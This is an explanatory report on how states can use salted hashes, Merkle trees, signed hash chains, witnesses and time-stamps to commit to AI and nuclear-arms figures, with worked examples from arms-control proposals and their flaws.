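The NSA's list contains no hash functions. Every item on it is public-key cryptography, in which one key is public and its owner keeps the other secret. How much should that, and the assurance about NIST's standards, reassure Country A? Two of those standards are for digital signatures, and both use hash functions, in different ways.

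- **FIPS 205** builds signatures out of nothing but hashing. According to Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry*, its security relies solely on hash functions, and it comes in versions for SHA-2, the family of SHA-256, and for SHAKE, which belongs to the SHA-3 family. But Quarkslab's *SLHDSA* explains that it relies on preimage resistance and related properties, and not on collision resistance.
- **FIPS 204** is based on lattices, but it hashes each message with SHAKE256 before signing. Anyone who could find collisions in SHAKE256 could get a harmless message signed and attach the signature to a different one.

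If the companies are right that these standards are unaffected, nobody has found a practical way to compute preimages or second preimages for SHA-256, or collisions for SHAKE256. But the main form of FIPS 205 would remain secure even if someone could find collisions in SHA-256, which is the attack a cheating state would want. The companies' claim is therefore slightly weaker evidence that a SHA-256 commitment is binding than it first appears.

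Other evidence makes such an attack unlikely. The NSA still accepts RSA and P-384 signatures as a stopgap, and both hash the message first, normally with a SHA-2 function. Hash functions should also generally hold up better than elliptic curves. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, argues that public-key schemes have a clean mathematical structure that an attacker can reason about, whereas the designer of a hash function sets out to destroy any structure. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is essentially a long series of additions, bit rotations and XORs, and each kind of step disrupts patterns that another would preserve. Aumasson wrote in July, before the December findings. By then, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had improved the best attack on a version of the cipher AES shortened from ten rounds to seven, and Aumasson took the failure to find anything stronger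 as a good sign.

The argument is persuasive about entirely new kinds of attack but less so about better versions of existing ones. Differential cryptanalysis broke MD5 and SHA-1. It is a partly experimental search for small input changes with unusually predictable effects, and AI systems can run experiments. For a record that has to stay binding for twenty years, a second hash function adds only one line of text, so Country A might as well include one.

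Older signature schemes are a more urgent problem. Philippe and colleagues want the state to sign each commitment so that it can't disown the commitment later. If Country A signed with a 256-bit elliptic curve and others learned to forge such signatures, Country A could dismiss an embarrassing commitment as a forgery, and a rival could publish fake ones in its name. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out in October how US agencies should replace vulnerable signatures, and NIST has since promised a faster timetable. A state starting now should sign with one of the new standards. FIPS 205 suits it well because that standard relies on hash functions, as the state's commitments already do.

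Some commitments also use elliptic curves, usually because they make it easier to prove things about the hidden number. In a Pedersen commitment, the state publishes

C = *r*G + *s*H,

where *r* is the figure, *s* is a random number, and G and H are two public points on the curve. It hides *r* perfectly. But if the state can work out the number *x* for which H = *x*G, it can replace *r* with any other figure *r*′ and open the same C with *s*′ = *s* + (*r* − *r*′)/*x*. To turn four incidents into two, it adds 2/*x* to the random number. Finding *x* is the problem that keeps elliptic curves secure, so if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, a state that knew the attack could rewrite commitments of this kind years after making them. The figures themselves would stay secret.

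Quantum computers would also affect some kinds of cryptography more than others. Preneel (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, expects that RSA and elliptic curves would have to be replaced if a large quantum computer were built. Preneel expects symmetric cryptography, such as ciphers, to need keys at most twice as long, and only huge quantum computers to threaten it.

### One string, one reading

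A state can change what a figure means without breaking the hash function if the record can be read in two ways. Suppose the record gives the number of chips as "412.000". A German official would read this as 412,000 and an American as 412. The digest matches under either reading because the string is the same, so Country A can choose in 2029 which number to claim.

Officials could also shift the boundary between the salt and the record, because nothing marks where the salt ends. If the salt consists of digits and letters, and the record begins "412000", they could later claim that the 4 was the last character of the salt and that they had 12,000 chips instead of 412,000. The announced format must therefore fix the length of the salt.

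Software creates subtler ambiguities. JSON, a common format for structured data, allows a file to contain the entry "incidents" twice, first with the value 4 and then with the value 2. The JSON specification discourages duplicates but doesn't define how programs should handle them, so some keep the first value and others keep the last. The rules should invalidate any record with a duplicate, missing or unexpected entry.

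Under a strict format, Country A's record might be a single line of plain text:

`METRICS-1;2027-Q3;DEFS=9c41…;CHIPS=0412000;OPS=3.1E26;HACKPCT=067;AISHAREPCT=038;INCIDENTS=04`

Each entry has a fixed place, width and unit. DEFS holds the digest (shortened here for space) of a document that defines the terms. Without it, Country A could keep its figure of four serious incidents but change the definition of "serious". It might say in 2029 that the term had included failed drills, or had excluded anything that happened on a military network. Officials also have to define the other entries, including whether the chip count includes chips in storage, whether the operations include a run that crashed and started again, and whether the model scored 67% on its first attempt or on the best of ten. If the definitions are public, outsiders can object to them before the first commitment. If some are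 secret, such as the contents of the hacking evaluation, their digest at least shows, when the commitment is opened, that nobody rewrote them.

A strict format also makes the known shortcuts harder to use. The forgers of MD5 and SHA-1 collisions needed room for meaningless filler after the text that differed, which is easy to hide in a PDF. In Country A's format, the salt comes first and every character of the record after it has a prescribed meaning, which leaves no room for filler. Officials could still choose salts freely, so the brute-force search would take the same 2^(n/2) attempts.

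## How are periodic commitments linked, dated and published?

In its simplest form, Country A's scheme produces eight unconnected strings. Officials can reveal a quarter's figures only all together, and an outsider who missed a string in 2027 has to trust Country A about its date. A fuller version hashes each figure separately, adds the previous quarter's digest and a fresh random number, and ends with a signature.

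### One root for five figures

To open figures one at a time, officials hash each one on its own. For the third quarter of 2027, the entry for the chip count reads

`METRICS-1;2027-Q3;DEFS=9c41…;CHIPS=0412000`

The other four entries begin the same way, so nobody can later pass off one quarter's figure as another's. Officials draw a separate 512-bit salt for each entry. With *e*₁ to *e*₅ for the entries and *s*₁ to *s*₅ for the salts, each entry has the digest

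Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

Country A could publish these five digests as a list. The IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a November 2025 internet standard for digital credentials, works this way. The issuer signs a list of salted digests, and the holder can then reveal, for example, a date of birth without revealing an address. A list works for five figures but gets long if the state wants to commit to a figure for every data centre.

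A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces a list of any length to one digest. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give rules for building one, which would arrange Country A's entries like this:

```
                  R
                /   \
           N1234     L5 (incidents)
          /     \
       N12       N34
      /   \     /   \
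    L1    L2   L3    L4
  chips  ops  hack  AI share
```

Each digest above the bottom row covers the two below it:

N₁₂ = H(1 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂)
N₃₄ = H(1 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄)
N₁₂₃₄ = H(1 ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)
R = H(1 ‖ N₁₂₃₄ ‖ L₅)

The leading 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from pairs of digests. Without them, someone could claim that L₁ ‖ L₂, which is 512 bits long, was a salt followed by an empty entry. The top digest, R, is the root and commits Country A to all five entries.

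Suppose Country A wants to open only the chip count in 2029:

1. Officials reveal the entry *e*₁, its salt *s*₁ and three digests, L₂, N₃₄ and L₅.
2. The outsider computes L₁ from the entry and its salt.
3. The outsider combines L₁ with L₂ to get N₁₂, then N₁₂ with N₃₄ to get N₁₂₃₄, and finally N₁₂₃₄ with L₅.
4. If the result equals the root that Country A published in 2027, this entry was in the tree.

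The three digests form the entry's path to the root and take up 96 bytes. In a tree with a million entries, a path would need only 20 digests.

The path is also why each of the five entries needs its own salt. Without salts, an outsider who received L₅ could hash all 100 possible incident counts and find the right one. L₂ would take at most 450 guesses, and N₃₄, which covers the hacking score and the research share together, would take at most 101 × 101 = 10,201. Because the tree lets an attacker guess each part separately, there would be only 10,751 candidates to try, compared with 4.6 × 10¹¹ for the record as a whole. A single shared salt would fail too, because officials would have to reveal it to open the chip count.

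### The quarterly statement

Officials now put together a public statement for the quarter. Let *t* be the number of the quarter, Rₜ its root, Bₜ a random number that a public service issued that day, and Dₜ₋₁ the digest of the previous quarter's statement. Then

Mₜ = *t* ‖ Rₜ ‖ Bₜ ‖ Dₜ₋₁
Sₜ = Sign(Mₜ)
Dₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Sₜ).

For the first quarter, D₀ can be the digest of the scheme's rules. Sₜ is a digital signature. Only the holder of Country A's secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Signatures under FIPS 205, the hash-based standard, take up at least 7,856 bytes, so Country A publishes Mₜ and Sₜ on a website. Dₜ fits on one line and can be published anywhere.

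Each signature covers a hash of the last signed commitment, as Philippe and colleagues suggest, so the state can't disown any part of its history. It might still try to, by claiming that thieves stole its key and forged the embarrassing statements. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) shows how to rebut this claim. If the signed document was reliably dated before the theft, the signature remains valid, because only the real owner could have made it then. Dₜ covers the signature, so a dated copy of Dₜ is enough. The dated copy also protects old signatures if their scheme later proves weak, as may have happened with 256-bit elliptic curves.

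Before publishing, officials should store the entries and salts in more than one place. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives similar advice for a public log of encryption keys, because an outsider can't tell whether the original data was lost or is being withheld.

### Proving the date

Bayer and colleagues explain dating in terms of cause and effect. To prove that a document existed before a certain moment, its owner must use it to cause an event that others can observe. A document can be shown to date from after a certain moment if it contains information that nobody could have predicted before then.

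Publication addresses the first half. If Dₜ appears in a newspaper on October 12, 2027, the statement, the root and the entries under it all existed by then. Bayer and colleagues recommend newspapers because libraries in many places keep them, which makes tampering very difficult. The company Surety has used the method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows Stuart Haber, one of its inventors, holding a 2018 copy of the *New York Times* with the current hash circled in red. Country A can edit its own website and may be able to pressure its own press, so at least some of the copies should be abroad.

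The US Department of Commerce (2025) has already tried this step with ordinary statistics. It posted the SHA-256 digest of its second-quarter GDP report on nine blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. On some, it used a small program that stored the digest and the time. Bloomberg Law's *US Puts GDP Data on the Blockchain in Trump Crypto Push* (2025) quotes officials who called this another avenue for the data, not a replacement. The report was already public, so its digest hid nothing and needed no salt, but Country A could send Dₜ through the same channels.

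Routine commitments can also fix figures before anyone knows which ones will be damaging. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, imagine a company that stamps every document on the day it is written. By the time anyone knows which documents are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. The same applies to some of Country A's figures, such as the chip count, since officials in 2027 may not know whether a high or low count will look bad in 2029. The incident count is different, because everyone involved knows at once that a lower number would be better.

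For the second half, Country A needs an unpredictable event to report, and a randomness beacon supplies one every minute. The beacon described in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* issues a 512-bit random value each time, along with a number, a time and a signature. NIST also puts a hash of the previous value into each new one, so even the agency can't quietly rewrite an old value. Hackaday's *NIST Randomness Beacon* (2014) gives the example of T-shirts printed with the value from midnight on December 31, which nobody could have made in the old year. If Country A's statement contains the value from noon on October 11 and its digest is in the next morning's newspaper, officials must have completed the statement in between.

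The position of the beacon value matters. In the formula above, it dates the statement but not the root, which officials could have computed years earlier. To date the entries as well, they have to include the value in each one:

Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ Bₜ ‖ *s*ᵢ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

Philippe and colleagues do something similar in their nuclear declarations, with a random number from an outside party. Including Bₜ also leaves less time for cheating with collisions. Officials who want two versions of an entry with the same digest can't finish preparing them until they know Bₜ, which gives them less than a day. Completing the 2020 attack on SHA-1 in a single day would have required about 54,000 graphics cards.

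A beacon value doesn't show when officials chose the figures, though. They could invent two years of numbers in January 2027 and hash five of them each quarter with a new beacon value. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that if any time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody back-dated the document. Publication is therefore more important for Country A than the beacon, which takes little effort to add.

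If Country A were the United States, outsiders might suspect it of knowing NIST's values in advance. It could include values from several beacons in its statement, such as those run by the University of Colorado and the League of Entropy, preferably with at least one in a country that doesn't trust it. The statement is fresh if even one of the values was unpredictable.

### What the chain prevents

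Each statement contains the digest of the one before, so the statements form a hash chain. Suppose officials in 2029 try to replace the statement for the third quarter of 2027. The new version has a different digest, which doesn't match the D₃ in the fourth statement. If they change the fourth statement to fit, D₄ changes as well, and so on up to the digest printed in the latest newspaper. Removing a quarter, inserting one or changing the order would break the chain in the same way.

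The chain is most useful when few people noticed the early statements. An outsider who becomes interested in 2029 can take one recent digest from a newspaper and use it to check everything Country A posts from earlier years. The chain would add little if thousands of people had saved every digest on the day it appeared.

Linking commitments in a chain doesn't stop Country A from keeping two chains. It could show a treaty body a chain that records four serious incidents in the third quarter of 2027, and show its parliament another that records two. It could then open each chain to the audience that had seen it, and both would pass every check. Cryptographers call this a split view. Haber and Stornetta knew of the problem in 1991, when they wrote that the only way left to cheat their time-stamping service was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

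Once Country A has split its chain, it can never merge the two versions, because each new statement contains only one previous digest. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026) describes such a fork as "permanent and easily detectable", but someone has to compare the two versions to detect it. If a treaty official and a member of parliament compare their latest digests even once, they will see that the digests differ, and Country A's signatures will prove that it made both statements.

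### Logs and witnesses

The web has the same problem on a much larger scale. A browser identifies a bank's website by its certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms the site's identity. A careless or hacked authority could issue one to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues describe, authorities enter their certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request.

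The log's operator must not be able to remove entries, so it keeps them all in one growing Merkle tree and proves that each new version extends the old one. For example, a log might hold one entry for each of Country A's quarterly statements, with the root K after four quarters. After seven, its root is H(1 ‖ K ‖ X), where X is a digest that covers quarters five to seven. To prove that the first four entries haven't changed, the operator reveals X. Anyone who kept a copy of K can then recompute the new root.

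This is a consistency proof. For a log with *n* entries, it needs at most log₂ *n* + 1 digests (rounded up), which is 21 for a million entries, whereas someone checking a hash chain has to go through every link. A chain is good enough for Country A, which will have made only 40 statements after ten years, but a state that made a commitment every minute would need the tree.

Consistency proofs don't prevent split views, because an operator can maintain two logs and give each reader valid proofs for one of them. Laurie and colleagues admit this and leave the remedy to others. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, lists several remedies, including letting readers compare what they have seen and posting roots on a blockchain. The most developed one uses witnesses, which are independent organizations that countersign the log's latest root. For Country A, a witness would do the following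 each quarter:

1. Check Country A's signature and the beacon value.
2. Check that the previous digest in the statement is the one it countersigned last time.
3. Countersign the new statement, unless it has already signed a different one for the same quarter.
4. Store the new digest.

The witness never sees the figures and has to store only one digest. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* says that witnesses don't judge the contents of a log. One honest witness can establish that a log only grows, but ruling out a split view takes several, because Country A could show each version to a different witness.

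The number of signatures outsiders require determines how many witnesses Country A would have to corrupt to show two audiences different statements for the same quarter. Two groups of *q* witnesses from a list of N share at least 2*q* − N members. If the treaty body and the parliament both require 7 signatures out of 10, at least four witnesses would have to sign both statements. If they require only 5 out of 10, the two groups may not overlap, and Country A could deceive both audiences without corrupting anyone. Valsorda's keyserver requires two of three. Valsorda also notes that a log can let ordinary users accept 3 of 10 if it regularly shows 8 of 10 to the people who monitor it, because any three and any eight must share a witness.

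Haber and Stornetta instead proposed using the document's digest to choose the witnesses at random. That is risky when the document comes from a state. If half of the candidates would lie for Country A and 20 are chosen, about one digest in a million would select only liars, and officials could find one by trying new salts. Making that search as hard as finding a collision in SHA-256 would take 128 witnesses, so a fixed list of ten institutions is more practical.

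Rival governments belong on that list. They have a strong reason to report a second version, and they can't invent one, because it would need Country A's signature. They could refuse to sign out of spite, so the rule shouldn't require all ten signatures. A treaty secretariat, a few national libraries abroad and some universities could fill the other places. No single government should be able to pressure enough of them to defeat the rule. The design of Sigsum, an existing log system, relies on a similar assumption that only a limited number of its witnesses will stop following the rules.

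The software for this exists, but the witness network is young. Transparency.dev counts 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians around the world, all backed by the same Google team. It also lists public witnesses that the team runs for development and staging, and a production version is still in preparation. A Chinese official would be unlikely to accept Google as the only guarantor of an American statement. IETF's *CLL* (2026), a draft from August, comes close to Country A's situation because it assumes that the party writing the entries also runs the log, and it leaves the checking to outside witnesses.

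Country A could do without most of these mechanisms because it publishes only one line four times a year, and several foreign newspapers could print that line for everyone to compare. Countersignatures are still useful because a reader can check them in a second, without looking up old newspapers in a library.

### What the schedule gives away

Commitments can leak information through their timing and number, even if nobody can read their contents. In the LessWrong thread *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, a former OpenAI employee discussed having AI companies publish hashes of their AI agents' activity in near real time. If an agent run later caused an incident, the company could show that it hadn't altered the record afterwards. The writer did not go as far as proposing this, partly because one hash per run would reveal the number of runs. Outsiders could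 then track how much AI labor a company was using and, from how far activity dropped when its employees were offline, infer how closely people were supervising the agents.

One reader suggested adding hashes of random strings as decoys. A random number of decoys would obscure the exact count, but a tenfold increase in activity would still show. To hide the trend completely, the company would have to add enough decoys to bring every hour to the same total, set high enough that real activity never exceeded it.

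Another suggestion in the thread avoids the problem. The company keeps a private log and publishes one commitment to the whole log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. That makes 1.7 million commitments a day, and observers can't learn anything about the agents from the number or timing of the commitments.

Country A's quarterly root works the same way at a slower pace, as long as officials keep to the schedule. An extra statement mid-quarter or a separate correction to an earlier figure would suggest that something had gone wrong. Corrections should therefore go inside the next regular record, where nobody can see them.

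The shape of the tree can also leak information. If Country A recorded each serious incident as its own entry instead of giving a total, opening any one entry would reveal the length of its path, and therefore roughly how many incidents there were. Officials can prevent this by using salted blanks to fill every tree up to the same size, for example 1,024 entries. Every path then has ten digests, however many incidents occurred that quarter. The IETF's standard for credentials allows decoy digests for the same purpose.

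Lateness is harder to avoid, because in some quarters the figures won't be ready in time. If the statement came out three weeks late, just after rumors of an accident, a rival would draw conclusions from the delay. Officials should therefore publish on the scheduled day and hash the entry "not available" in place of any missing figure, since its hash will look like any other.

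## How have arms-control researchers used hashed declarations?

Nuclear-armed states have a problem similar to Country A's. A treaty that limits warheads has to start from a list of how many each side has and where they are, but a rival could use that list to pick targets. Since at least 1990, researchers have designed ways for a state to commit to such a list without revealing it. These designs remain proposals, and some contain mistakes that a state hashing its AI figures could easily repeat.

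### From sealed envelopes to digests

The IBM physicist Garwin (1990) proposed an early version of the idea in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits that covered about 60,000 tanks and other conventional weapons on each side. Every battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its equipment each day. Inspectors would choose a battalion, receive its list in plain text and compare it with the equipment in the field. Garwin likened the encrypted file to a "perfectly secure envelope" that nobody could forge or destroy. The sender could also delete part of the encrypted text, so that even someone with the key couldn't read it. The rest could then be used only to check a list that the owner had chosen to reveal, which is also how a digest works.

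In 2003 two neighboring chapters of a book on nuclear disarmament applied the idea to warheads. Fetter, in *Stockpile declarations*, describes four levels of detail, from a country's total number of warheads up to a list of each one with its serial number and location. He doubts that states will share the most detailed list soon, and suggests that Russia and the United States could meanwhile exchange complete lists periodically in encrypted form. They would release keys in stages, first for the totals, then for the numbers by type and facility, and later for a sample of individual warheads. Fetter doesn't mention hashing, and refers readers to the next chapter, by Garwin, for the details.

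In *Technologies and procedures for verifying warhead status and dismantlement*, Garwin thinks that few informed decision makers would hand over an encrypted list of all their warheads' locations, because they would worry that a rival might learn to decrypt it. He therefore proposes replacing each line of the list with its SHA-1 digest. A 160-bit digest is too short to contain the line, so it cannot be decrypted. He thinks the other side loses nothing, since the owner of an encrypted list could always refuse to decrypt it. States could start exchanging digests before agreeing to reveal anything, and could add dummy lines to conceal how many warheads they had.

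Garwin's description has no salt. Each line contains the date and exact time, which makes every digest different but doesn't stop a rival from guessing the serial number and location and testing the guess. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a study for the US National Academies, corrected this by adding at least 1,024 random bits to each line. It presents encryption and digests as two ways to do the same job, and it already calls a digest a "commitment". The study reported no known deficiency in SHA-1, though Wang and her colleagues published their attack on it the same year. But the study also advised joining the outputs of two or three hash functions as insurance.

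The study's best argument is for starting early. States won't exchange detailed lists until they trust each other, and they can't build that trust without exchanging information. By the time they are ready, the chance to record how many warheads existed in the early years will have passed. With digests, a state can make the record now and reveal it when relations improve. It also has to decide whether to tell the truth, before it knows which entries others will ask to see.

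### What a few spot checks can show

Nobody has to open the whole list to test it. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the entries are false and that inspectors check *k* entries chosen at random. If they always recognize a false entry when they see one, the chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^k.

The National Research Council gives the example of a country that declares 500 missiles with four warheads each but has put eight on 100 of them. A fifth of the missiles break the declaration (*f* = 0.2), so ten random inspections would have about a 90% chance of catching the violation, and twenty would have about a 99% chance.

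The formula is an approximation if the inspectors never check the same entry twice. For a list of N entries, of which M are false, the exact probability is

P = 1 − C(N − M, *k*) / C(N, *k*),

where C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries out of N. The difference matters for short lists. In an example of Fetter's, 10% of the warheads at a site are invalid and inspectors check 20. They find at least one invalid warhead with a probability of 88% if the site is large, but 93% if it holds only 50 warheads.

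A 90% chance of catching a cheat is different from a 90% chance that the state is honest. That also depends on what outsiders believed beforehand. If they started with a probability *c* that the state was honest and the checks turned up nothing, the new probability is

*c*′ = *c* / (*c* + (1 − P)(1 − *c*)).

If P is 90%, someone who was 90% confident at the start would end up 99% confident, and someone who started at 50% would end up at 91%.

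These calculations cover only entries on the list. A warhead that the state never listed has no digest, so no random draw can select it. Fetter considers unlisted warheads the harder problem. He points out that even inspectors allowed to go anywhere at any time would have few clues about where to look for a well-hidden stockpile. He puts more hope in historical production records, which experts could compare with one another and with old intelligence. Inspectors used this approach to check South Africa's account of its enriched uranium after the country gave up its nuclear weapons.

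### An escrow for North Korea

Glaser and Philippe (2017) returned to the idea in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposing that nuclear-armed states commit to the numbers, types and storage locations of their warheads long before anyone inspects them. A state could later use the old records to show where a particular warhead had been. Inspectors also might not need to attach physical tags to warheads, because they could compare the opened entries for a site with what they found there.

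Two years later, they and the computer scientist Edward Felten worked out a complete design for North Korea. The United States wanted the country to declare all its nuclear and missile sites at the start of disarmament talks. North Korea had reason to fear that such a declaration would serve as a target list if the talks failed. Philippe and colleagues proposed that North Korean diplomats instead present a single digest of 256 or 512 bits. The digest would be the root of a Merkle tree and would commit North Korea to the full list, which it could then reveal one site at a time.

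In an ordinary Merkle tree, the owner can prove that an entry is present but can't easily prove that one is absent, since it might be anywhere in the tree. The researchers solved this by giving every place in the country a fixed position:

1. Lay a grid over the map from 37.5° to 43.5° north and from 124° to 131° east, with one point for each minute of latitude and longitude. That makes 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points, about 1.9 kilometers apart from north to south and 1.4 from east to west.
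2. Count each point's distance in minutes from the north-western corner, first to the east and then to the south. Write both numbers in binary with nine digits each.
3. Read the resulting 18 digits as directions from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. They lead to exactly one leaf.
4. In that leaf, put a salted commitment either to the details of the site there or to the statement that there is none.

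The nuclear complex at Yongbyon, for example, lies about 105 minutes east and 222 minutes south of the corner. In binary these numbers are 001101001 and 011011110, so its leaf is at the end of the path 001101001011011110. An outsider who knows the coordinates knows which leaf must hold the answer, so North Korea can't give different answers in different parts of the tree.

The researchers expected North Korea to declare 100 to 200 sites, so more than 99.8% of the leaves would be empty. The salt makes empty leaves look like the others. To open a leaf, North Korea would reveal the leaf's contents and 18 digests, one for each level of the tree. With 256-bit digests, the 18 digests would take up 576 bytes and the entire tree about 17 megabytes.

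The information about a site is itself in layers. The outer message, *m*₀, contains the salt, a random number from the inspecting side, the coordinates, the type of facility and its status. It also contains the digest of an inner message, *m*₁, which lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site:

*m*₀ = salt ‖ inspectors' number ‖ site details ‖ H(*m*₁).

North Korea could open *m*₀ when it agreed to discuss a site, and *m*₁ just before the inspectors came. The inner message needs its own salt, like any entry the owner opens separately.

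The design assumes that North Korea first agrees to a freeze, under which it would stop producing weapons material and leave its weapons in place while satellites watched for movements between sites. Inspectors would then visit sites one at a time and compare what they found with the opened entries. Each accurate entry would make the sealed ones more credible, but how much more depends on who chooses the order of visits. The United States would prefer to pick sites at random, in which case the sampling formula applies. North Korea might prefer to start with sites that everyone already knows about, but accurate entries for those would be weak evidence about the rest.

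Philippe and colleagues also address missing entries. If the United States suspected a site that North Korea hadn't revealed, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether the site was in the declaration. If it was, both sides would wait for a later inspection. If it wasn't, inspectors would go there at once to check for forbidden activity. The researchers argue that the risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

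That threat depends on American intelligence, because the United States has to suspect a place before challenging it. A challenge also reduces North Korea's secrecy. If the site is in the tree, the answer confirms what had only been a suspicion, and the United States could use a long series of challenges to test its own target list. Because it would challenge places it suspected, it would hit declared sites more often than the roughly one in a thousand attempts expected from random coordinates. An agreement would therefore need to limit the number of challenges. North Korea might fill the leaves for many innocent caves and tunnels so that it could always answer that the place was declared. But it would have to describe each one falsely, and inspectors would eventually discover this when they visited.

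The researchers also suggested repeating the commitment at regular intervals, in a signed chain like Country A's quarterly statements. The original case lost its urgency when the talks broke down at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, weeks after the article appeared.

### Empty silos without a treaty

A state can also publish digests when nobody is negotiating with it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. Russia had offered to keep the main provisions in force for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало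 врагом хорошего*, 2026).

In September 2025, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), which proposes an approach called "demonstrative verification". A state announces a limit on its own weapons, publishes a procedure for checking it and carries out the procedure in public, in view of commercial satellites. In the paper's main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It wants to show that at least 200 are empty without revealing which ones.

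1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a confidential list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each line and publishes the 200 digests.
3. Every six months it holds a demonstration. At a fixed minute on the day before, a randomness beacon at the University of Chile issues a new value. The first 32 bits select one line of the list and the next 32 bits select another.
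4. The state opens both lines, and anyone can check them against the digests.
5. The last bit of the beacon's value decides which of the two silos the state will show the next day.

Patton and Podvig chose the Chilean beacon because most countries would regard it as neutral. The beacon draws on sources including earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. Patton and Podvig would also accept the EuroMillions lottery, which publishes random numbers twice a week under heavy scrutiny.

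It is hard to show that a silo is empty, because existing satellite pictures of open silos rarely reveal whether there is a missile inside. The state could light the interior, or it could leave the cover open for a long time, which would be persuasive because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment. It could also stream a video of the opening, with a live radio broadcast in the background to prove the time. The crew would prove the place by painting a pattern beside the silo for satellites to find later.

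Nobody has reported a test of the full procedure. The UNIDIR report only outlines an experiment, which would ideally use one of about 50 empty silos in the United States. UNIDIR has tried some physical parts of such checks. In its *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, a team explored using satellite images to support on-site inspections. The team also used a radiation detector to confirm that one container was empty, and the detector picked up an anomaly in another, which held depleted uranium.

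The six-month interval is meant to protect the state's secrets. Patton and Podvig calculate that ten years of demonstrations would disclose only 20 empty silos, even if the state never moved a missile. Their count leaves out the other line that the state opens at each demonstration. Twenty demonstrations involve 40 openings, which would reveal about 36 different silos because some would be repeats.

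### Ten digits and eight characters

The report's appendix gives an example in which a typical line is "Silo D-96*8096460246" and its published digest is 9967533a. This format would be insecure if a state copied it exactly, because the random number and the digest are both too short.

The random number has ten digits and the 300 silo names are public, so there are only 3 × 10¹² possible lines. If the state published full SHA-256 digests, the eight-card machine described earlier could try every line in 14 seconds. It could compare each result with all 200 digests at once, so a single search would reveal every empty silo and, by elimination, the silos that might hold missiles.

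Short digests cause the opposite problem, because they let a state swap one silo for another after publishing its declaration. Eight characters are 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion different digests. There are 10¹⁰ possible random numbers, so on average 10¹⁰ / 2³² ≈ 2.3 of them will make any given silo name match any given line. Suppose the beacon selects line 138, and the silo on that line holds a missile. Officials can take the name of an empty silo and try random numbers with it until the digest comes out as 9967533a. This works for about 90% of names, and the eight-card machine takes less than a twentieth of a second for each one. A state with only ten empty silos would almost certainly find one that matched.

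| Format | What a rival can find out | What the state can open |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit number, full digest | The whole list, in 14 seconds | Only the silo it committed to |
| Ten-digit number, eight characters | That about 10% of the silos aren't on a given line | Almost any silo it likes |

Neither version is both hiding and binding. Patton and Podvig write in the appendix that the digests are "truncated here to eight characters", perhaps only to fit the page. But the same passage describes SHA-256 as returning 32-bit values, when it returns 32 bytes, and an official who took that literally would publish the short form. Page space does not explain the length of the ten-digit numbers, because the report calls them long. A 512-bit salt and a full digest would solve both problems.

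### Catching a false list

Now suppose that the state uses proper salts and digests but lies about its silos. It has 150 missiles instead of the permitted 100, so 50 of the 200 silos on its list are really loaded. Each demonstration shows one silo from the list at random and has a 25% chance of hitting one of the 50. The draws come from the full list each time, so the simple sampling formula is exact. After eight demonstrations, the chance of catching the state is

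1 − (1 − 0.25)⁸ ≈ 90%.

Eight demonstrations take four years, and smaller violations take much longer to detect:

| Loaded silos on the list | Chance of detection each time | After eight demonstrations | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 90% | 4 years |
| 20 | 10% | 57% | 11 years |
| 10 | 5% | 34% | 22.5 years |

This would be slow for a rival who wanted early warning, but the state has to weigh even a 25% chance of being caught by satellite with a missile in a supposedly empty silo.

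The state could avoid that embarrassment if it had time to remove the missile after the draw. Patton and Podvig argue that one day's notice is too short, because removing the front section with the warheads takes at least several hours by their estimate, and removing the rest of the missile takes several more. It isn't clear that those times add up to a day. They also argue that hiding 50 extra missiles would require 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which other countries would notice. But a state that can clear a silo overnight only has to clear the one that is drawn. It would be safer to hold the draw a few hours before the demonstration and have satellites photograph both selected silos in between.

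Duplicates are a more serious weakness. A state with 150 missiles in 300 silos has only 150 empty ones, but it can fill its list by entering 50 of them twice. Every entry then names an empty silo, so satellite checks will never reveal the cheating.

This is why the procedure opens two lines. If both name the same silo, the state is caught. But the first line has to be one of the 100 that have a twin, and the second has to be that twin:

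(100 / 200) × (1 / 200) = 0.25%.

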